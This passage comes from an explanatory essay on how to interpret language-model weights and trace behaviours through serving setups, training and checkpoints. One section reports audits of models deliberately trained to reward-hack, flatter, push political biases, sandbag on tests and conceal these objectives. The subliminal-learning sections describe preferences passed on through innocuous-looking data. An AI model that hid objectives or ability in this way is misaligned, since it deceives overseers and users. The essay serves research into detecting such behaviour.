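The most direct approach is to take one weight at a time and find out when it matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for samples of weights from four small language models. Two of the models were dense, which is the normal case, and two were sparse, meaning that their training had forced nearly all weights to zero. The samples came from the MLPs, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. (The attention layers move information between tokens.)

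In one study, researchers set each nonzero weight to zero in turn and noted where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. They then had another language model write a short rule, as a Python function, to pick out those places. One weight, for example, mattered around speech words such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere and then back on only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while switching it back on only where the rule did not apply could undo at most 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of all positions, because otherwise a rule that applied everywhere would pass.

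| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Passes reliably across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

About one in eight weights in Pythia-70M seem to have a simple explanation, but the figure drops to one in 250 when the explanations are tested on other text. Any method that judges an explanation on the same examples it was derived from can mislead in this way. Even the explanations that pass the test describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

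A common explanation for the poor result in dense models is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this sharing during training. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. They trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss.

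The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP contains one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and a second that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head (a unit that copies information from earlier tokens) uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes. Freezing the rest of the network left performance on such tasks intact, and removing the circuits' nodes severely damaged it. The circuit does not fully explain what its parts do, because its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network and this task uses only nine of them.

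Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake the model would make. On their account, the model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the average and lead the model to close too few brackets. When they tried longer lists, the model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unknown error is better evidence for the circuit than reproducing known answers, because the researchers had not selected the circuit for its ability to predict that error.

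Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted in detail, even though they had chosen them for their apparent simplicity. They expect that sparse models like these will probably never match the best dense ones, and they had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The method also requires training a new model. They have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two, but someone who downloads an ordinary release cannot apply the method to it directly.

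Bilinear layers also have to be built into the model from the start. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. If the sums are x1 + 2·x2 and 3·x1, the output is 3·x1² + 6·x1·x2, so the weights show directly how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. An ordinary MLP can't be expanded this way because each neuron passes its sum through a curve or a threshold. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the simple mathematical form of bilinear layers makes their weights easier to decompose.

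Parameter decomposition works on ordinary networks. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one pattern from the activations and writes another. A weight of 5 may be the sum of 3 from one matrix and 2 from another, so a single weight can have several functions. Early versions recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

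Their method trains the pieces together with a second network that estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Training favours needing few pieces, but the model's output must also stay about the same when any combination of the others is removed. This is stricter than removing them all at once. Suppose one piece raises the score of "she" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unnecessary, even though removing just one would change the output a lot. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

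About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. Many were easy to label. One pair makes the model attend to the most recent tokens by acting through several heads at once, though researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single "previous token head". Removing one piece of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other pieces of the same kind changed it very little. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

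Their own measure of completeness is less encouraging. Completely removing the pieces that the method judged unnecessary raised the original model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The model had reached that level after only 8 to 12% of its pretraining compute. With random, partial removal, the loss was equivalent to 27% of that compute. The description therefore omits most of what the model gained in the later part of pretraining, which may include the behaviour that a user wants to explain. The pieces also withstood only a limited search for damaging combinations. The divergence from the original model's predictions (zero when two predictions agree) was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160.

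### Starting from activations

Much of the work on large models begins with activations rather than weights. Researchers run the model on many texts, record its activations and look for recurring patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts on which it is most active. According to Barez and colleagues, this worked on models with billions of weights by mid-2024.

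Autoencoders also lose much of a model's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model performed about as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its pretraining compute. Their own figure of 8 to 27% is for a whole model, but that model is much smaller than GPT-4, so the comparison can't show which method would do better on GPT-4.

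Features show what a model represents, but not how it gets from one representation to the next. Researchers try to trace these steps with circuit tracing. They replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are extra networks that approximate an MLP's output from its input using a few features. They can then follow which features contribute to which others on one chosen input, and draw these connections as a graph. Because the graph describes the replacement rather than the original model, it is essential to test it by suppressing or strengthening a feature in the original and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits found through such substitutes may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's own mechanisms.

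The size of the dictionary is one such choice. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on their 67-million-weight model, and the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. One broad feature often became several narrow ones. If the number of "concepts" found in a model depends on how many the researcher allowed for, that count is hard to treat as a fact about the model. Parameter decomposition was less sensitive to this choice, with the number of pieces in use staying between 6,500 and 7,000 over an eightfold range of capacity.

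The pieces reproduced the model's behaviour with fewer active elements than the transcoders needed, but this advantage disappeared when the transcoders had the same training objective. Another language model was about equally good at spotting the odd one out among texts that activate a piece and among texts that activate a feature of a transcoder trained in the usual way.

Both approaches are also limited by the choice of text. An autoencoder cannot learn a feature that never appears in its training texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim needed text to see what a weight did, and Bushnaq and colleagues needed it to learn which pieces mattered. Either method may miss a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase, even if it is fully present in the weights, unless someone includes that phrase in the text.

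### Several explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. They trained a network to compute XOR that was small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, for them to list every possible circuit. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single circuit often allowed several consistent interpretations of its neurons.

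They also worked in the other direction, starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. To test a match, they took a neuron's value from a run on one input, inserted it into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed with perfect scores, each in several places in the network.

The counting network shows how this can happen. Suppose it answers "yes" whenever its XOR output is above 0.5. One researcher claims that h1 counts the inputs that are on. Another claims that h1 is an OR signal, for which 1 and 2 mean the same thing, and that the network computes "OR but not AND". Moving values of h1 and h2 between runs produces six combinations, and both accounts predict the right answer for all six. But when h2 is 0, the exact output is 1 if h1 is 1 and 2 if h1 is 2, so the network does treat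 those values differently. The researchers had a complete record of the weights and activations throughout, but the yes-or-no test discarded the exact output, which they needed to tell the two accounts apart.

Better interventions can narrow the choice, though. Researchers can measure probabilities instead of the top answer, remove components in many combinations, or predict a new error, as Gao and colleagues did. The tiny XOR network may also exaggerate the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pretrained language models from three families as they answered ordinary questions. It tested every subset of the group of neurons that an analyst would normally report. Alternative groups that also sufficed were common when the model was unsure of its answer but less common when it was confident.

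Interventions also require choices, however. To remove a neuron, the researcher has to replace its value with something else, such as zero, its average or a value from another input. In the same study, setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with resampled ones led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits change when researchers make different but defensible choices in the analysis, and that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so they are not just different descriptions of the same mechanism.

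Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. That seems reasonable for a programmer who wants to correct one kind of error and can test the correction. It is less reasonable for someone who has to vouch for a model in untested situations, since two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree there, just as the counting and comparing networks disagree at 0.5. That person should at least repeat the analysis with another removal method and report whether it finds the same circuit.

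### Searching for a hidden objective

The circuit studies above began with a behaviour the researchers had already chosen, but an auditor may not know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues simulated this situation. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking (getting a high score in training by means the designers did not intend) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

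Four teams are too few to show which form of access made the difference, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. AI agents can play the game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers gave the same game to an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and training data search were key to winning.

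This evidence concerns the agents rather than the human teams. The agents tended to fixate on early ideas and lose track during long investigations, and Anthropic had used the same game to develop them, which may have inflated their scores. Still, one of the two decisive tools needed the training data, so an auditor working from an open-weight release could not use that tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tested a wider range of cases. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model with a given set of tools, made up to ten guesses, and succeeded if at least one was right.

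With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many opening passages, which the target continued as plain text rather than as a conversation. Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and less consistently. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by three to four percentage points, partly because the investigator followed misleading results instead of better leads.

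Individual cases could look much more impressive. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the investigator found in only 1 of 16 runs through chat. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about them, and found the bias in 8 runs. But with the plain-text tool, which doesn't read activations, it found the bias in 15.

Anyone with the weights can run the model in ways that ordinary chat services do not allow, and in these experiments that freedom was more useful than the ability to look inside the model. *AuditBench* classes the plain-text tool as "black-box" because it works only with text input and output, but an ordinary chat window does not allow it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) likewise counts continuing a half-written user message as a black-box method, while noting that standard services do not provide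 it. The paper adds that outside auditors generally have only black-box access to models before deployment.

How the models were trained also made a large difference. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. The rate was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. An auditor who finds nothing in a released model will usually not know which group it resembles. All 56 models acquired their behaviour in a short, narrow round of training, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to audit than a model whose problem developed gradually.

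Auditors did less well in another game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave them five models, some of which hid part of their ability during tests. Using prompts and activations, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They classified two correctly once they could also train the models, which requires the weights or a service that can update them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability every time. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors could not treat improvement as proof that a model had hidden its ability.

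## What the final weights leave out

Odd behaviour in a released model may not come from its weights. Other software turns the conversation into tokens, picks new tokens from the probabilities the network computes and carries out any tool calls, and a fault in any of it can look like a fault in the model. Even when the weights are the cause, they contain no record of the training that produced them.

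### The same weights on two servers

Anyone can offer an open-weight model as an online service, and the services do not all behave alike. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) calls the performance of the company's open-weight model, Kimi K2, "inconsistent across API vendors". Moonshot therefore published a test of tool calls, which are the model's requests for other software to do something, such as run a search.

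vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a developer ran this test on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Out of about 4,000 requests, Kimi K2 made 218 successful tool calls. On Moonshot's own service it made 1,286.

Most of the failures came from the chat template, a small program that joins the messages of a conversation into one text and marks who wrote each part. The text should have ended with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but Kimi's template did not declare the option that adds it, and for security reasons vLLM passes a template only the options that the template declares. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. A second fault inserted a stray piece of code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty. In a third, vLLM discarded valid tool calls because their identifiers had a slightly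 unusual form.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of successful calls rose to 1,007 (or 971, according to another passage in the same post). The correction changed a configuration file but not the weights, as comparing file hashes from before and after would have shown.

Another 318 calls still broke the required format, compared with none on Moonshot's service. In some, the model called a tool that was not available in that request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. The service also renames old tool calls in the conversation to the format the model expects. Part of Kimi K2's reliability on that service therefore comes from software that nobody could find by studying the weights.

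### Prompts, sampling and arithmetic

The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, can matter just as much. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a preference for wolves through further training with a system prompt stating that the model was ChatGPT. With that prompt, the model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The figure was 13.0% with an empty system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who used only the default prompt would have missed the preference.

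Sampling settings control how the program picks a token from the model's probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures shift them towards the likelier tokens. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says wrong settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users had reported. The company's service now requires a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering.

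Some providers also store the weights in fewer bits to save memory, so they run slightly different weights under the same name. Moonshot AI checks for damage from this with AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems that need long answers, because the damage may not show up in short tests. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a small error has more chances to spread in a long answer.

Even with the same files, prompt and settings, the output can vary from run to run. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, bfloat16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding 1 and 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Processors usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it. When two tokens are almost equally probable,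 a tiny difference can reverse their order, which may change the rest of the answer. This can happen even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token.

Identical runs of a model can give different outputs. In a study quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines attributes this to changes in the load on the server, rather than to parallel processors finishing their additions in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. A server handles several requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect how it divides up the sums, so the answer to one user can depend on how many others are using the service. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's account of the study, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All runs matched once the software did its sums independently of batch size, which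 added about 34% in overhead. This variation hardly affects an average over thousands of answers, but it can easily mislead someone trying to explain a single answer.

Before blaming the weights for a difference between two runs, an investigator should hold these things fixed:

- the exact weight files and their numerical precision
- the tokeniser and chat template, which are best checked by comparing the token numbers that reach the model
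- the system prompt and all earlier messages, including the format of past tool calls
- the temperature, other sampling settings and maximum answer length
- the available tools and any filter or constraint outside the model
- the serving software and, if possible, the batch size (otherwise, repeat each prompt often enough to measure the variation)

### Random rewards and better maths scores

If a base model and its post-trained version still differ with all of this fixed, training caused the difference. In one set of experiments from 2025, searching the data and rewards of the last training stage would not have revealed the cause, even though that is the obvious place to look.

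The experiments in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model answers each maths question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its reward was above the average for that question, and less likely if it was below. Replacing the correct rewards with random ones still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the format raised it by 13.8.

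*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with other models. Random rewards again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B noticeably, but they did little for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and eventually made it worse. Even the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model gained only marginally.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, the rule by which GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move in one round. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards should roughly cancel out, because the rewards contain no information about maths. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 stops gaining at 0.12. A token at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1, but its fall stops at 0.72. On balance, random pushes therefore make likely tokens more likely and strengthen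 habits the model already had, so a model without a useful habit would have nothing to gain. The Qwen model often wrote program code as part of its working. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had been trained on the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often each model completed the question word for word, and how often it then gave the correct answer. They repeated this with LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen was released.

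| Model | MATH-500: rest of question | MATH-500: correct answer | LiveMathBench: rest of question | LiveMathBench: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

A model is unlikely to reproduce half of these questions unless it has trained on them. Wu and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged its ability. The researchers conclude that memorised test questions are the main cause of the earlier gains.

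The evidence that Qwen memorised MATH-500 is strong, but the arithmetic experiment is less conclusive about what caused the gains. It changed the type of problem as well as removing the leak, and a habit that helps with varied competition problems may not help with long sums. Both explanations could also be true, since recalling a memorised solution could be one of the habits that clipping strengthens.

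Part of the gain may not come from learning. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of Qwen's base models, and that much of the apparent improvement only restores the score the model gets without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better should at least beat what a good prompt achieves without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a prompt that, with no training, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, it is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards.

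Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly affects entropy, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Its training questions came from datasets that Qwen does not list among its sources, but those datasets could still have reached Qwen through web pages. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, so it largely assumes the memorisation explanation instead of testing it.

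All of these explanations place the cause in the model before reinforcement learning or in how researchers measured it, so a complete log of the random rewards would not help. An investigator would need the base model for comparison and, to settle whether test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, the data itself, which is not public.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In supervised fine-tuning, the training examples are at least not random, but reading them may not reveal how they change the model. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, the researchers use a system prompt to tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else. They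 fine-tune a "student" on the remaining numbers and ask for its favourite animal. In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), one student trained on 25,800 number sequences answered "cat" 87% of the time.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model. A model with two weights shows why the starting point could matter:

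```
number output = w1 + w2
owl output    = w1

start:    w1 = 0,    w2 = 0     number 0,  owl 0
teacher:  w1 = 1,    w2 = 0     number 1,  owl 1
student:  w1 = 0.5,  w2 = 0.5   number 1,  owl 0.5
```

The student trains only to match the teacher's number output. The gradient is the same for both weights, so they rise together until their sum is 1. The student then has half of the teacher's owl preference, although it saw no examples about owls. If a second student's owl output is w1 − w2, training on the same numbers gives it the same weights, but its owl output stays at 0. In a large network, the starting weights help determine which changes affect both numbers and owls, so a student with different starting weights may, like the second student, learn the numbers without the owl preference.

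For small changes, the argument extends to networks of any size. Let Δ be the change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each number output. The teacher's number outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. With squared error as the loss and a learning rate of η, the student's first step is ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. This first step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about. If the two started from different weights, the student's J no longer matches the teacher's, so this result is no longer guaranteed.

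In the basic experiment, the teacher's weights do not change, since its preference comes from a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such a prompt acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. Undoing that change in the student removed more than half of the preference. The vectors were also specific to a model. Qwen's vectors helped Qwen predict numbers it had written under the same prompt, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

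*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with several versions of Pythia-160M. Some shared their starting weights, some shared the order of their training data, and others shared neither. The researchers had to train two of the models themselves because they found that published models supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

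| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is well above chance, so a shared start is not strictly necessary. It still makes a large difference to the strength of the effect, and so does the rest of pretraining, as the drop from the first row to the second shows. When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of from finished text, different models passed on the preference about as well as identical ones. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names. When Tang and colleagues removed these names from a version of the training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M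 to the larger Pythia-410M.

The same file of numbers can also affect two checkpoints of the same model differently, depending on their stage of pretraining. Tang and colleagues used each of several checkpoints from a single Pythia run as both teacher and student. Numbers from the step 85,000 teacher gave later checkpoints a stronger preference than they gave the step 85,000 checkpoint itself.

Subliminal learning is also fragile, and researchers disagree about why. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues consider the effect an artefact of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank sets how many independent directions of change it allows. In their experiments the effect peaked at a middle rank and vanished when they trained all the weights.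 Feng and colleagues dispute this, because when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 (the 87% above) and fell steadily as the rank rose. Training all the weights gave only 3% on the same data, but it did pass on the preference when they used far more examples. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer without LoRA. They used the simplest optimiser, which contradicts a claim by Blank and colleagues that the effect needs an optimiser such as Adam.

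A developer who finds that a model favours cats might search its fine-tuning data and see only numbers. To explain the preference, the developer would need to know which model generated the numbers, which checkpoint the fine-tuning started from and which settings it used, information that the file of final weights does not contain.

### Whether history matters once the weights are known

Training can affect a model's output only through the weights, so two training runs that ended with exactly the same weights would have produced the same model. For someone who has the weights, the training history is therefore irrelevant to how the model computes an output.

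The argument also holds for some further training. Two identical models that start a new run with a fresh optimiser, the same data and the same random choices will stay identical. The argument fails when the old run continues, because the weights don't determine the optimiser state. In the worked example of Adam, the same batch lowered the weight when the running averages were intact and raised it when they had been reset.

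Even when the weights determine the result of a new training run, they may not let someone predict it. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that expressed a love of bears either in the opening lines or at the end. Both groups of teachers were about equally fond of bears, but those trained on documents with the statement at the start passed on much less of the preference. The difference must be in the weights, but testing the teachers' own preferences did not reveal it, and the training documents gave a better clue. Someone with only the weights could still run the further training and see the result, but would have to repeat this for every dataset of interest.

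The objection fails even in the two-weight model when the question is why a behaviour arose. The student there reached w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0.5 by copying numbers from a teacher that preferred owls. Another student could reach the same weights from examples with explicit targets of 1 for the number output and 0.5 for the owl output. Deleting every example about owls would have prevented the preference in the second student but made no difference to the first. Real networks have many more weights and may keep traces of their training, as Qwen did when it completed half of the MATH-500 questions. But to infer the cause of such a trace, an investigator has to know what other training histories would have left behind, and the final weights come from only one history.

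## Following a behaviour through training

By giving each checkpoint in a series the same test, a researcher can find out roughly when a behaviour appeared and whether it later weakened or reversed. For the model that writes "she" after "nurse", this would narrow the search for a cause to the text the model processed in one part of training. The procedure has six steps:

1. State a question that scores can answer, such as "When does the model first prefer 'she' to 'he' in 80% of sentences about nurses?"
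2. Choose a few checkpoints spread over the whole run.
3. Choose a measure, and fix any threshold before seeing the results.
4. Run all the chosen checkpoints on the same prompts with the same settings.
5. Find the last checkpoint clearly before the change and the first one clearly after it, then test any others in between.
6. Repeat the test on another training run.

### Which checkpoints to test

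Language models learn some things within the first few dozen steps. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that Pythia models gave to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". The probabilities of the correct forms began to climb by about 100 million tokens, around step 48, and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. If EleutherAI had saved only every thousandth step, the first checkpoint after the starting weights would have come at 2.1 billion tokens, long after the climb began. Ai2 released no OLMo 3 checkpoints early enough to show the onset.

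Pythia's ten extra checkpoints up to step 512 cover this period. Each step number is twice the one before, so the checkpoints locate an onset to within a factor of two, whether it happens at step 5 or step 500. Evenly spaced checkpoints would be either too far apart at the start or needlessly close together later. The learning rate is still rising at this stage, because Pythia's warm-up lasts 1,430 steps, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). Slow progress in the first few checkpoints may therefore only mean that the updates were small.

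Progress is easiest to compare across runs when plotted against tokens, because the amount of text per step varies. Step 10,000 comes after 21 billion tokens in Pythia but after 84 billion in Prelude. Spacing checkpoints evenly along the axis is even less reliable than plotting by step. Pythia's steps 1 and 2 are 2 million tokens apart, while steps 1,000 and 2,000 are 2 billion apart, so steady learning would seem to speed up a thousandfold. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, a set of notes on the suite, therefore recommends measuring change per token.

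Testing every checkpoint is rarely necessary. For *PolyPythias*, a set of repeated Pythia runs discussed below, the researchers used the early checkpoints and then roughly one in ten of the later ones. Developers may also publish scores for only some checkpoints. According to the notes on Pythia, one 70M model has 154 checkpoints but only 27 published score reports.

### Which measure to use

A pass-or-fail score can make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 60, 70, 80 and 90%, its chance of a correct answer rises from 3% to 8, 17, 33 and 59%. A graph of correct answers would climb steeply only in the later steps, although the chance of getting each token right rose by 10 percentage points every time.

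Scoring a choice between two answers as right or wrong has a similar problem. If "she" is the right answer and its probability relative to "he" rises from 49% to 51%, the score for that sentence jumps from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 even if the probability reaches 99%. A continuous measure, such as the log-probability of the right answer, records all of these changes.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used both kinds of measure on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and the likely mistake is the repeated name, "John". Their accuracy score is the share of sentences in which the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Their continuous measure is the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. This difference equals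 the natural logarithm of the ratio of the names' probabilities.

In the official 160M Pythia model, accuracy fell to 31.7% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing. The average logit difference was then −0.75, which makes the wrong name about twice as probable as the right one. Accuracy later rose to nearly 100%, and by the end of training the average logit difference was +3.79, which makes the right name about 44 times as probable as the wrong one.

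Other common measures would not have shown this dip. At the low point, the wrong name ranked about 15th on average among all possible next tokens and the right name about 29th. A test that required the model to write "Mary" would probably have given a score near zero, without showing that the model ranked "John" higher. The loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

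The logit difference can mislead too. It rises if the model merely lowers the score of "John", even if some unrelated name overtakes both. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also compared the right name with a third name that was not in the sentence. They chose the lowest-scoring checkpoint with one set of names and measured it with another, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually low partly by chance, and using the same sentences for both would exaggerate the dip.

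### Putting bounds on an onset

In this invented example, a model answers 100 two-option questions. The researcher counts the behaviour as present once the model's true accuracy exceeds 65%. The last column gives the approximate 95% interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions.

| Step | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51% | 41–61% |
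| 2,000 | 49% | 39–59% |
| 4,000 | 58% | 48–68% |
| 8,000 | 71% | 62–80% |
| 16,000 | 84% | 77–91% |
| 32,000 | 86% | 79–93% |

The observed scores cross 65% between steps 4,000 and 8,000, but the intervals at both steps include 65%, so the model may have crossed it before step 4,000 or after step 8,000. The last checkpoint clearly below 65% is step 2,000, and the first clearly above it is step 16,000. At Pythia's batch size, sampling error widens the range of possible crossing points from 8–17 billion tokens to 4–34 billion.

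With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the intervals at steps 4,000 and 8,000 would shrink to 55–61% and 68–74%, and the onset would again lie between those two steps. More questions cannot narrow that range, but a checkpoint at step 6,000 could. If the developer had not released the checkpoint at step 8,000, even a perfect test would leave a range of 4,000 to 16,000 steps.

These bounds assume that the model crosses the line once and stays above it. The dip in Pythia shows that this can be wrong. A researcher who tested only steps 512 and 10,000 would have missed the dip and seen an ordinary improvement. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, not how much the onset would move if someone retrained the model with another seed.

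### Why a mid-run checkpoint is not a finished model

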